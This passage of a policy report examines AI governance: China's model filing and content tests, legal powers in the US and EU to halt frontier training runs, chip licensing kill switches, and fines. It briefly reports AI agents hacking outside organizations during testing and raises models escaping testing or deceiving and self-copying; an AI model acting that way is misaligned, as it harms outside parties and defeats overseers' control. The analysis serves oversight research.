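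Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies now only have to register their security assessments and don't need a license. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The testing supports Sheehan's view because it can delay a product launch long enough to have much the same effect as a refusal. According to one of the lawyers, a company can't formally fail, but it can be stuck in repeated rounds of changes for a long time.

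### What the tests measure

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks that developers must look for in training data and in the model's answers. A group of eight is mainly political, with risks such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, but it also includes pornography and violence. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

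| What the developer prepares | Minimum size | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None (used to filter data and answers) |
| General test questions | 2,000, updated monthly | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | No more than 5% refused |

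For the general test, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank and has people check the model's answers, then draws at least 1,000 for an automated check. A model can give 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 and still pass. The two refusal tests use at least 300 questions each. In a 300-question test, a model may answer up to 15 questions it should refuse, or refuse up to 15 it should answer. The limit on wrong refusals keeps developers from passing with a model that refuses everything about Chinese history or politics.

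The standard also requires developers to check a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting data from it. They can't use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also keep records of where their data came from and regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior.

These requirements are less strict than they look, because the developer writes the questions and runs the tests. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of a 2024 draft, points out that the tests did not require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. The final version keeps the question-and-answer format. Developers may also be able to fake some of the paperwork, for instance by concealing training data that breaks the rules.

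The standard is only a recommendation, but regulators use it as a benchmark and sometimes ask for more. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. Officials also run their own tests, though no official source explains what these cover. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus on content.

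### A lighter process for applications

Many companies build products on someone else's model. If an application directly calls a model that already has a filing, its provider needs only a registration (*dengji*) with the local CAC office. A travel company that adds a chatbot based on a filed Alibaba model would use this process. This saves regulators from testing the same model hundreds of times, but it works only if the application uses the model its provider names.

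Applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product page. This makes a missing filing fairly easy to notice, because a user, competitor or app store can look for the number and check it against the official list.

### Numbers and waiting times

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The system has grown quickly:

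| Date | Generative AI services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first two figures come from a CAC report that Cui (2025) covered in China Daily, and the third comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). All three count services, so they don't measure the number of separate training runs.

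The list of filed algorithms is much longer. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organizations in November 2025. About three-quarters of the organizations had filed only one. Tencent had filed the most, with 33.

The generative AI filing took an average of two months in Beijing as of February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a compliance guide, gives three to six months nationwide. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, the algorithm filing can take 40 working days. The CAC doesn't publish unsuccessful applications, so the Beijing average may leave out companies that are still revising their models or have given up.

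Beijing shortened the process partly by helping applicants. Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026) describes four service stations that explain the rules and check companies' documents before submission. The city plans to let the stations handle some registrations, with officials spot-checking the results. Local governments also have an economic reason to speed up filings. Pi and colleagues found that Shenzhen offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each registered algorithm.

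The speed of the filing process may limit scrutiny. The CAC completed 133 generative AI filings in September and October 2026, roughly three every working day. Provincial offices may have done most of the testing, but Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify the technical documents they receive.

### Can a large training run go unreported?

Under the filing rules, a developer can lawfully complete a training run of any size without telling the CAC. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. The measures set no compute threshold, and the national standard doesn't require developers to report how many chips they used or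 where the chips were.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. It has to file only when it wants to offer the model to the public, not when it installs the chips, starts the run or finishes it. It could use the model internally for a year, for example to write code or help develop a successor, without filing. Even if the company filed on the day the run ended, officials would not test the model until it was complete and easy to copy.

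The EU's notification duty is better for early detection because it can apply before a run starts. Both that duty and China's filing requirement apply wherever the model was trained. If the Hangzhou company had trained its model on rented chips in Malaysia, it would still need a filing to offer the model in China.

A new training run for an existing service may be even less visible in the filings. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and under the standard they should repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update. Yet the CAC's announcement for September and October 2026 lists only one changed filing, although Chinese developers update their models often. Either most updates don't count as changes to the filing, or the CAC handles them without announcing them. By November 2025, DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-V3 and several later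 models but had only two entries in the algorithm list, the first from June 2024.

China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, also require an expert review of research on algorithms that can mobilize public opinion. The measures don't set a compute threshold either, and a committee at the developer's own institution usually does the first review. Officials may learn of a large training run in other ways, such as through state-owned cloud companies or power suppliers, but the filing system doesn't require developers to report it.

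### Removals and penalties

The main penalty for not filing is losing access to the market. Regulators can stop a launch, have an app removed or order a provider to suspend its service. Fines under the 2022 provisions are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). Pi and colleagues say the people responsible can face criminal liability in extreme cases.

In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign against AI abuses and made failure to file or register one of its first targets. By early July, it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The total also includes cases of weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated content and "data poisoning" (planting harmful material in data that AI systems use). The CAC didn't say how many lacked a filing, so the total doesn't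 show how common evasion is.

Beijing's regulator also reported acting against 57 apps and 2,337 accounts in the first stage, again without breaking the totals down by violation. But the figures show that regulators can remove many services within about three months. Regulators also opened a channel for the public to report violations, so they didn't have to find every service themselves.

App stores do some of the enforcement and can block an unfiled app before anyone downloads it. During the campaign, Huawei added a check of generative AI filings and labels to its store's review process.

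Prosecutors have brought at least one criminal case against AI service providers, but it concerned pornography. An appeal court heard the case in January 2026, according to that month's issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree.

### How services stay outside the system

Some companies lawfully avoid filing by choosing different customers. Bit Wise expected the burden of filing to push developers toward business customers, or toward launching abroad while they waited for approval at home. It is unclear which products require filing, since some people in the industry said that regulators had also asked for filings for products meant only for businesses.

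It is also unclear whether the Interim Measures cover a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The measures regulate services, and publishing weights without running a chatbot may not count as providing a service. A company that later builds a public service on the model would still have to file, but anyone could have downloaded the weights by then.

Others launch without filing. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 large models in China and estimated that about 45 percent had completed a filing. The rest were not necessarily illegal, because research institutions had developed 60 of them and may never have planned to offer them to the public, and other developers may still have been waiting.

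A large public service would find the system harder to evade than a small app would. A small app built on an unfiled model can probably run for weeks or months before anyone notices. A chatbot with millions of users can't realistically do so, because it needs app stores, advertising and a visible filing number.

Hiding a training run is easy because there is no duty to report one. A domestic developer can wait until release to file, and a foreign company that rents chips in China but serves only customers elsewhere doesn't have to file at all. The filing rules also don't cover models that the Chinese government or military uses internally, and no other government could use the system to check on them.

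Foreign enforcers learn little from the public record. Each entry in the algorithm list gives the algorithm, company and product names, a short statement of purpose and a number. The CAC publishes these lists as separate Word files instead of a searchable database. They show which companies offer AI services, but not which completed a frontier training run or what chips they used.

### Content control or a base for wider oversight

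On one reading, the system is mainly censorship. The keyword library has to cover only the political and discrimination risks, and the test questions give these risks extra weight. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) finds that the standards reflect leaders' concern about content the Communist Party objects to.

The history of the standard supports this reading. An official technical document from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The draft national standard of May 2024 omitted that passage, and the final version lists 31 risks but does not name these dangers among them. The second stage of the 2026 campaign also focuses on content, including false information, impersonation and harm to minors.

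The other reading is that China can use the system for more than censorship. Pi and colleagues call it an expandable regulatory infrastructure because the CAC has repeatedly added duties without creating a new agency or procedure. The CAC began with recommendation algorithms, then added synthetic content, generative AI and, in 2025, labels for AI-generated material. Officials already test models before release and know which companies provide them. Standards bodies are also looking at hardware, and Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports plans for practical security guidelines on AI chips.

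The CAC may already have some of the information needed to estimate training compute. The algorithm filing covers the model's architecture, and the Interim Measures let officials ask about the scale of its training data during an inspection. Officials could calculate the approximate compute used from the number of parameters and training tokens. A compute threshold would therefore require little more than an extra line on the filing form, though a dishonest developer could understate the parameter or token count.

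The evidence that the filing system serves content control is stronger today because it comes from what the tests measure, while the evidence that it serves wider oversight is mostly about what regulators could add. If they added a question about compute, they would still get the answer only after the training run, and they would get no answer for models that developers kept internal. To close these gaps, China would need a new legal duty that begins before training and covers internal models.

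### What changed in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, includes a new article on AI that promises state support for research and computing infrastructure, as well as stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a clearer basis in national law for future AI rules, but it doesn't require developers to report training runs. The amendments also raise the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, so AI providers could face these higher fines if they break its provisions.

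The filing system has kept expanding. Measures on humanlike AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on July 15, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The CAC's September and October filings included one such service and three services that run directly on phones.

A general AI law could go further. It has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that China has not enacted it. The July issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* reports that the national planning agency said it was speeding up work on the law. Until a text is public, nobody outside the government can tell whether the law will regulate training.

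In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign users' access to them through a website, app or API. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

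The export controls are still a draft, but companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Unlike the generative AI filing, this interim requirement can apply before a model reaches the public. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad might have to register if it sends a listed technology to the foreign site for training. If it trains the same model in Inner Mongolia and keeps it in China, it has no export to register.

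## Orders to stop a training run

When enforcers find an unauthorized run, someone with legal authority must order it to stop. In the United States and the EU, no official clearly has the power to do this just because a run is too large or the developer failed to report it. To halt a run now, a government would need another legal ground, such as an export violation, a broken promise to the public or a foreign interest in the chips.

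An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. An emergency administrative order comes from a government agency and takes effect at once, usually before any hearing. Both can apply to the training itself, so a court or agency can use them before a model is finished.

A market restriction bars a company from offering a product to customers or requires the company to withdraw it. It can't stop a training run, because a model still in training has no customers. The prospect of losing a large market might discourage a developer from spending $140 million on a run, but not if the developer plans to use the model only internally.

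### Market restrictions in Europe

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a model's risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Before requesting risk reduction, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

A Commission spokesman said on September 11, 2026, that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, which raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission does not appear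 to have ordered a recall so far.

The main obstacle to halting a run is Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds it unclear whether this exemption covers all of planning, pre-training and refinement or only part. If it covers pre-training, the Commission has no power over most of a frontier run.

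The European Commission's guidelines support a broader reading. Under them, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and providers should assess and reduce risks from then on. But the guidelines aren't binding and don't mention a power to halt training.

The Commission would have its best case for stopping further training of a model already on the market. Under the guidelines, further training by the provider is part of the same model's life, so the Commission could argue that pausing it is a way to reduce risk under Article 93. The argument would not work for a successor trained from scratch, because that would be a new model not yet on the market.

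The Commission also gained an emergency power in July 2026. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a violation. Its regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market. Since the wording allows other measures, the Commission could try to order a pause in training by a developer that had failed to notify it. The developer would reply that Article 2(8) puts training outside the Commission's powers, and the EU's courts would have to decide.

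### Injunctions in the United States

The leading American case on injunctions is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's sonar exercises off southern California because sonar can injure whales. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending, must show four things:

1. They are likely to win the case.
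2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships is in their favor.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

The Court sided with the Navy. It said a mere possibility of harm is not enough, and it gave great weight to the military's need for realistic training.

To show that it is likely to win, a government has to name a law that the developer is breaking. California's SB 53 provides for civil penalties, not orders to stop training. The state's attorney general could use a general law against unlawful business practices, which allows injunctions, but a judge would probably order the developer to publish its missing safety framework and let the run continue. New York's act offers a better ground from January 2027 because it forbids developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the developer could file that statement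 the same day.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can seek injunctions against deceptive business practices. If a developer publicly promised to pause training when a model became dangerous and then carried on, the FTC could argue that the promise was deceptive. That argument would work only against companies that had made such a promise. Copyright owners can also ask a court to stop a company from using infringing copies of their work. Such an order might interrupt a run of any size, but the developer could end the dispute by paying the owners.

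Irreparable harm is also hard to prove, because training by itself usually injures nobody. The government would have to show that someone was likely to steal or misuse the model, or that the model was likely to escape. Evidence that AI agents have hacked outside organizations during testing would help, since it shows that a model can do damage before release.

Congress could remove much of this difficulty by banning unlicensed runs and stating that a court should halt them without separate proof of harm. It would have to say so clearly. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the usual four conditions to a federal agency's request for an injunction because the statute didn't set a different test.

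If the evidence is strong, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing the developer first. In federal court, the order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for another 14. It binds outsiders who know of it and work with the developer, so a cloud provider that knew of the order could not keep the run going for the developer.

### Emergency export orders

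BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing to prevent an imminent export violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, longer than a hundred-day training run. While it is in force, nobody may supply the named company with goods covered by US export rules or service those it already has.

A denial order makes chips harder to keep running, but it doesn't require anyone to switch them off. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1-405B, a 3,000-chip cluster would have about 140 interruptions in a hundred days. Restarting the software would fix some of these. A company with enough spare parts and its own technicians could probably finish the run anyway.

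In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a different export power against an American developer. In a letter dated June 12, the department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert.

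The episode shows that the US government can take a finished model out of use almost immediately. The legal basis is less certain because, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on the question.

Commerce could send a similar letter about a model in training. The developer would then have to keep its foreign staff away from the unfinished model, which might cripple a team that depends on them. But US citizens and permanent residents could continue the run, because training a model in the United States and keeping it there is not an export.

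### Presidential emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the strongest tool a president has against a foreign developer. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A president could use it to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, which the November remote access rule appears not to cover. The law exempts information, and the company might argue that a model's weights qualify, but renting computing power looks more like an ordinary service.

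An American company training on its own chips is much harder to stop this way. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize defense work and allocate materials and facilities. In theory, the president could assign a developer's chips to a defense project, displacing its training run. The Biden administration used the act only to obtain information, including safety test results, as Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

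A president who ordered a training run stopped without a statute authorizing it would probably lose in court. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do so.

The current administration relies heavily on discretion. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) argues that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework that followed the order, so it was unclear which models the framework covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

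Informal pressure may therefore be the quickest way to stop a domestic run. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that a senior defense official threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative AI companies. A developer that feared losing its foreign customers might pause a run without a formal order. But officials could also threaten a company that had broken no rule, and a company that gave in would have no order to challenge in court.

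### What the bills in Congress would allow

Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This duty would apply to a developer that takes steps to start a training run.

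The bill bars only deployment, which it defines as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. A developer that refused to join the program would face daily fines but no order to stop training, and the ban would not prevent it from using the finished model internally. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and proposals for monitoring AI hardware. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill mainly as a foundation that Congress could build on.

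The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from July, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, a condition that a model in training would not meet. The sponsors' summary, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers more broadly to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". If the final law used those words, it might cover an unfinished model.

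Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by January 3, 2027.

### The free-speech objection

A developer could argue that an order to stop training violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas. A language model also produces text. On this view, stopping a run is a prior restraint, an order that prevents speech before it happens, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional.

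The usual reply is that training is conduct. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government can restrict conduct that has an expressive element if it has an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more than necessary. A limit of 10^26 FLOP applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on chemistry papers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

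Developers have a good response in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), where the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. The government can therefore violate the First Amendment by burdening the materials that speakers need, and a developer could argue that chips are like ink.

The comparison is imperfect because a compute limit would be based on the danger of the finished model, while Minnesota had no comparable reason to single out newspapers. A court would probably uphold an order based on the size of a run and evidence of physical danger. It would be much more likely to strike down an order that officials issued because they disliked what the model might output. Congress could strengthen the law by requiring a judge to review every stop order within days.

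### Racing a hundred-day run

An order can be lawful and still come too late. If investigators discover a hundred-day run on day 60 and need 45 days to get an order, it arrives on day 105:

60 + 45 = 105

By then, the model has been complete for five days. An order would have to come in less than 40 days to stop the run before it ends.

Stopping a run quickly has limited value because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. A 10^26 FLOP run completes 10^24 FLOP a day, so even an order that took five days would leave the developer with a model trained for 65 days on 6.5×10^25 FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The developer could also move the saved copy to another cluster and finish training there. Renting 29,000 H100s for the remaining 35 days would cost about $49 million at $2 per chip-hour. To be useful, a stop order therefore has to bar the developer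 from using the saved copies as well as the chips.

A mandatory waiting period would save more time than faster courts. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it, so that officials can review the deal. If developers had to do the same before a large training run, officials could seek an injunction before training began. This would not help against developers that kept their runs secret.

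### What to do about a finished model

If the model is already complete, a government can try to have it destroyed. The FTC has made companies delete smaller AI systems. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. The company had to delete the models it had built with those photos and confirm the deletion in writing. The FTC obtained similar terms from the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over facial recognition in its stores.

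The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. It could apply the same reasoning to a frontier model if the developer had deceived people to get the training data, but a model is not deceptive just because it is large. All three companies agreed to their orders, so these cases don't show how a court would respond to a developer that fought to keep a model worth billions of dollars.

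Nobody can prove that no copy of a model's weights remains. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes. They fit on one portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer them in less than two hours. Inspectors can examine storage systems and access logs, and executives can swear that they have deleted everything, but none of this would reveal a drive in an employee's desk.

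Deletion can still be worthwhile. A company that hid a copy could not openly sell access to it, and any employee who knew about it could report it. If the company did delete the model, replacing it would cost another $140 million and take a hundred days. Deletion can't be undone if the company later wins its case, so a court would probably order the company to lock the model away first and destroy it only after a final judgment.

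### Switching off the chips

The easiest way to carry out a stop order is to suspend the developer's cloud account, since the provider can keep serving its other customers. The provider should preserve the developer's files but block access to them, because they include both the evidence and the latest copy of the model.

If the developer owns the chips, officials could have the utility cut off the power. A 2025 Texas law requires many new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for disconnecting them during grid emergencies, so remote disconnection is practical. But the law doesn't authorize disconnecting a site because of what its chips are computing. Backup generators could keep a site running for some time, and a power cut would affect everyone else in a shared building. The developer could resume training from its last saved copy of the model once it found power elsewhere.

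Some researchers propose chips that would stop working without a renewable license. The system would work in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secure clock or operation counter and a key for checking licenses.
2. The licensing authority signs a license for that chip, valid for a set time or number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature before it does more work.
4. If the license expires and no new one arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

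This would reverse the usual effect of delay, because a run would end if officials did nothing. If licenses lasted 30 days and officials discovered the run on day 60, the chips would stop by day 90 at the latest. With weekly licenses, they would stop by day 67. Shorter licenses are riskier for honest users, though, because if the licensing system failed for more than a week, chips that hospitals and banks rely on could stop too. A hacker who stole the signing key could also keep forbidden runs going.

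No government or manufacturer has deployed such licensing for AI chips. Ansari classes it as needing research. The Chip Security Act would not advance its deployment, since the bill expressly does not require a kill switch.

### Who could actually be stopped

A stop order poses little risk today to the American developer with 29,000 H100s, because its run is legal and officials would have to stretch a law written for another purpose. If Congress banned unlicensed runs and authorized injunctions, an order would be very hard to evade, because the company couldn't move its cluster quickly and a judge could jail executives who defied the court. Its best chance would be to finish the run before anyone noticed, or to hide a saved copy of the model.

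An American injunction cannot reach the foreign company that rents 3,000 chips through intermediaries if both the company and the data center are abroad. BIS has more leverage over the cloud provider, which depends on American chips and could close the account the same day. The company could then rent from another provider and continue from its last saved copy of the model, losing perhaps a week or two. Evasion is therefore easy, or moderately difficult if providers warn each other about customers they have cut off.

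A national government can ignore any order from a foreign court or agency. A denial order might cut off its supply of spare parts from American companies, but the government could get parts through the same smugglers who supplied its chips.

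## Fines and whether they deter

A government can still fine a developer when an order comes too late to stop a training run. Fines are the main penalty in the frontier AI laws now in force, but American fines are small compared with the cost of a frontier run. European fines could be much larger because they rise with a company's revenue.

### Maximum fines

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its seriousness, but only from large developers. New York and Illinois will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So none of them punishes a developer just for training a very large model.

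Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine providers that break the Act intentionally or negligently, including those that withhold information or refuse access to a model.

The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, which could make the Act harsh on start-ups. Renting 3,000 H100s for a hundred days costs $14.4 million, so a company with no revenue could face a fine larger than the cost of its training run.

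| Law | Status | Maximum fine | Does it grow daily? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | Not stated | State attorney general |
| New York and Illinois acts | Passed | $3 million per repeat violation | Not stated | State attorneys general |
| EU AI Act | In force | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No, but duration counts | European Commission |
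| Great American AI Act | Proposed | $1 million per violation | Yes | US attorney general and participating states |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | $1 million per violation, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Yes | US attorney general and, except for emergency orders, participating states |

### The federal draft of June 2026

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. A large developer that went 100 days without a required safety framework could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the lapse as one violation.

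The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties may still be less strict, because the state laws don't clearly limit fines for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. But the draft also sets its maximum per violation, so ten different violations on the same day could bring ten fines.

The US attorney general would enforce the draft, along with any state attorneys general who opted in to receive developers' reports. They could also seek injunctions to make developers comply. A state's case would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore halt a state's case by filing its own, then settle on easy terms. The fines and audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

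### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the daily fines but drops the three-year limit. Its basic duties apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, whatever their revenue. Heavier duties apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

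The bill would bar these larger developers from training a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, which the June draft did not require. The fine for training without one is $10,000 a day, so a hundred-day run that cost $140 million would draw a fine of $1 million, adding 0.7 percent to its cost. The bill's general fine of $1 million a day also covers this section, so the government might seek that instead, but a court would probably apply the fine Congress wrote specifically for this duty.

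The largest fine would help enforce a new power to stop training. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed by the Secretary.

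Anyone who broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison. A judge would have to enforce the order even without separate proof of irreparable harm. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not lawfully resume training from a saved copy. But the Secretary would need evidence of imminent danger, and the size of a training run would not be enough.

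The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which would displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It does not appear to have had a committee vote, and it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it.

### What the Commerce Department would learn

Under both proposals, Commerce would learn a lot about developers' risks but almost nothing about their hardware. The June draft would give Commerce incident reports within 15 days, reports on the risks of models that developers use internally, and outside audits every six months.

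The FRONTIER Act would shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and require risk summaries about every three months. Commerce would also learn who owns at least 5 percent of a privately held developer. Independent assessors would report at least twice a year on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

In both proposals, the rules for developers don't require them to report how many chips they have, where the chips are or when a run will start. An assessor with access to a company's staff and systems might come across an undeclared run, but the assessor's task is to judge safety practices. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to list their clusters and planned runs in the disclosure statement.

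Another weakness of the June draft is that it bars governments from regulating a company with information that the company gave to Commerce's AI center. The passage seems meant to encourage voluntary cooperation, but a developer could cite it to keep its own reports out of an enforcement case.

### When a fine outweighs the gain

Economists usually express deterrence as a comparison of expected costs and gains. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

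p × F > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F the fine and G the gain from the violation.

If a training run costs $1 billion, a $1 million fine adds 0.1 percent to that cost, even if the developer is certain to be fined. A fine of $1 million a day for 100 days totals $100 million. At a 50 percent chance of punishment, the expected fine is $50 million, or 5 percent of the cost of the run. Many developers would accept a 5 percent increase, since chip prices and delays can change a budget by more than that.

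To see whether such fines would deter, suppose Congress banned the run and the developer expected a $200 million profit from it. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $403 billion. The table applies the EU's 3 percent limit to both revenue figures.

| Fine | Amount | Expected cost at a 50% chance, as a share of the $1 billion run | Chance of punishment that cancels a $200 million gain |
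|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine of $1 million | $1 million | 0.05% | Not even certainty is enough |
| $1 million a day for 100 days | $100 million | 5% | Not even certainty is enough |
| 3% of OpenAI's revenue | $390 million | 20% | 51% |
| $10 million a day for 100 days | $1 billion | 50% | 20% |
| 3% of Alphabet's revenue | $12.1 billion | 600% | 1.7% |

The EU's maximum fine would be large enough to deter Alphabet even if the company were almost certain to escape punishment, but regulators seldom impose the maximum. In July 2026, the EU fined Google $1 billion under antitrust rules that allow fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. The fine was about 0.25 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, or one-fortieth of the limit. One-fortieth of the AI Act's limit would be about $300 million, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed about two-thirds for the expected fine to outweigh the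 $200 million gain.

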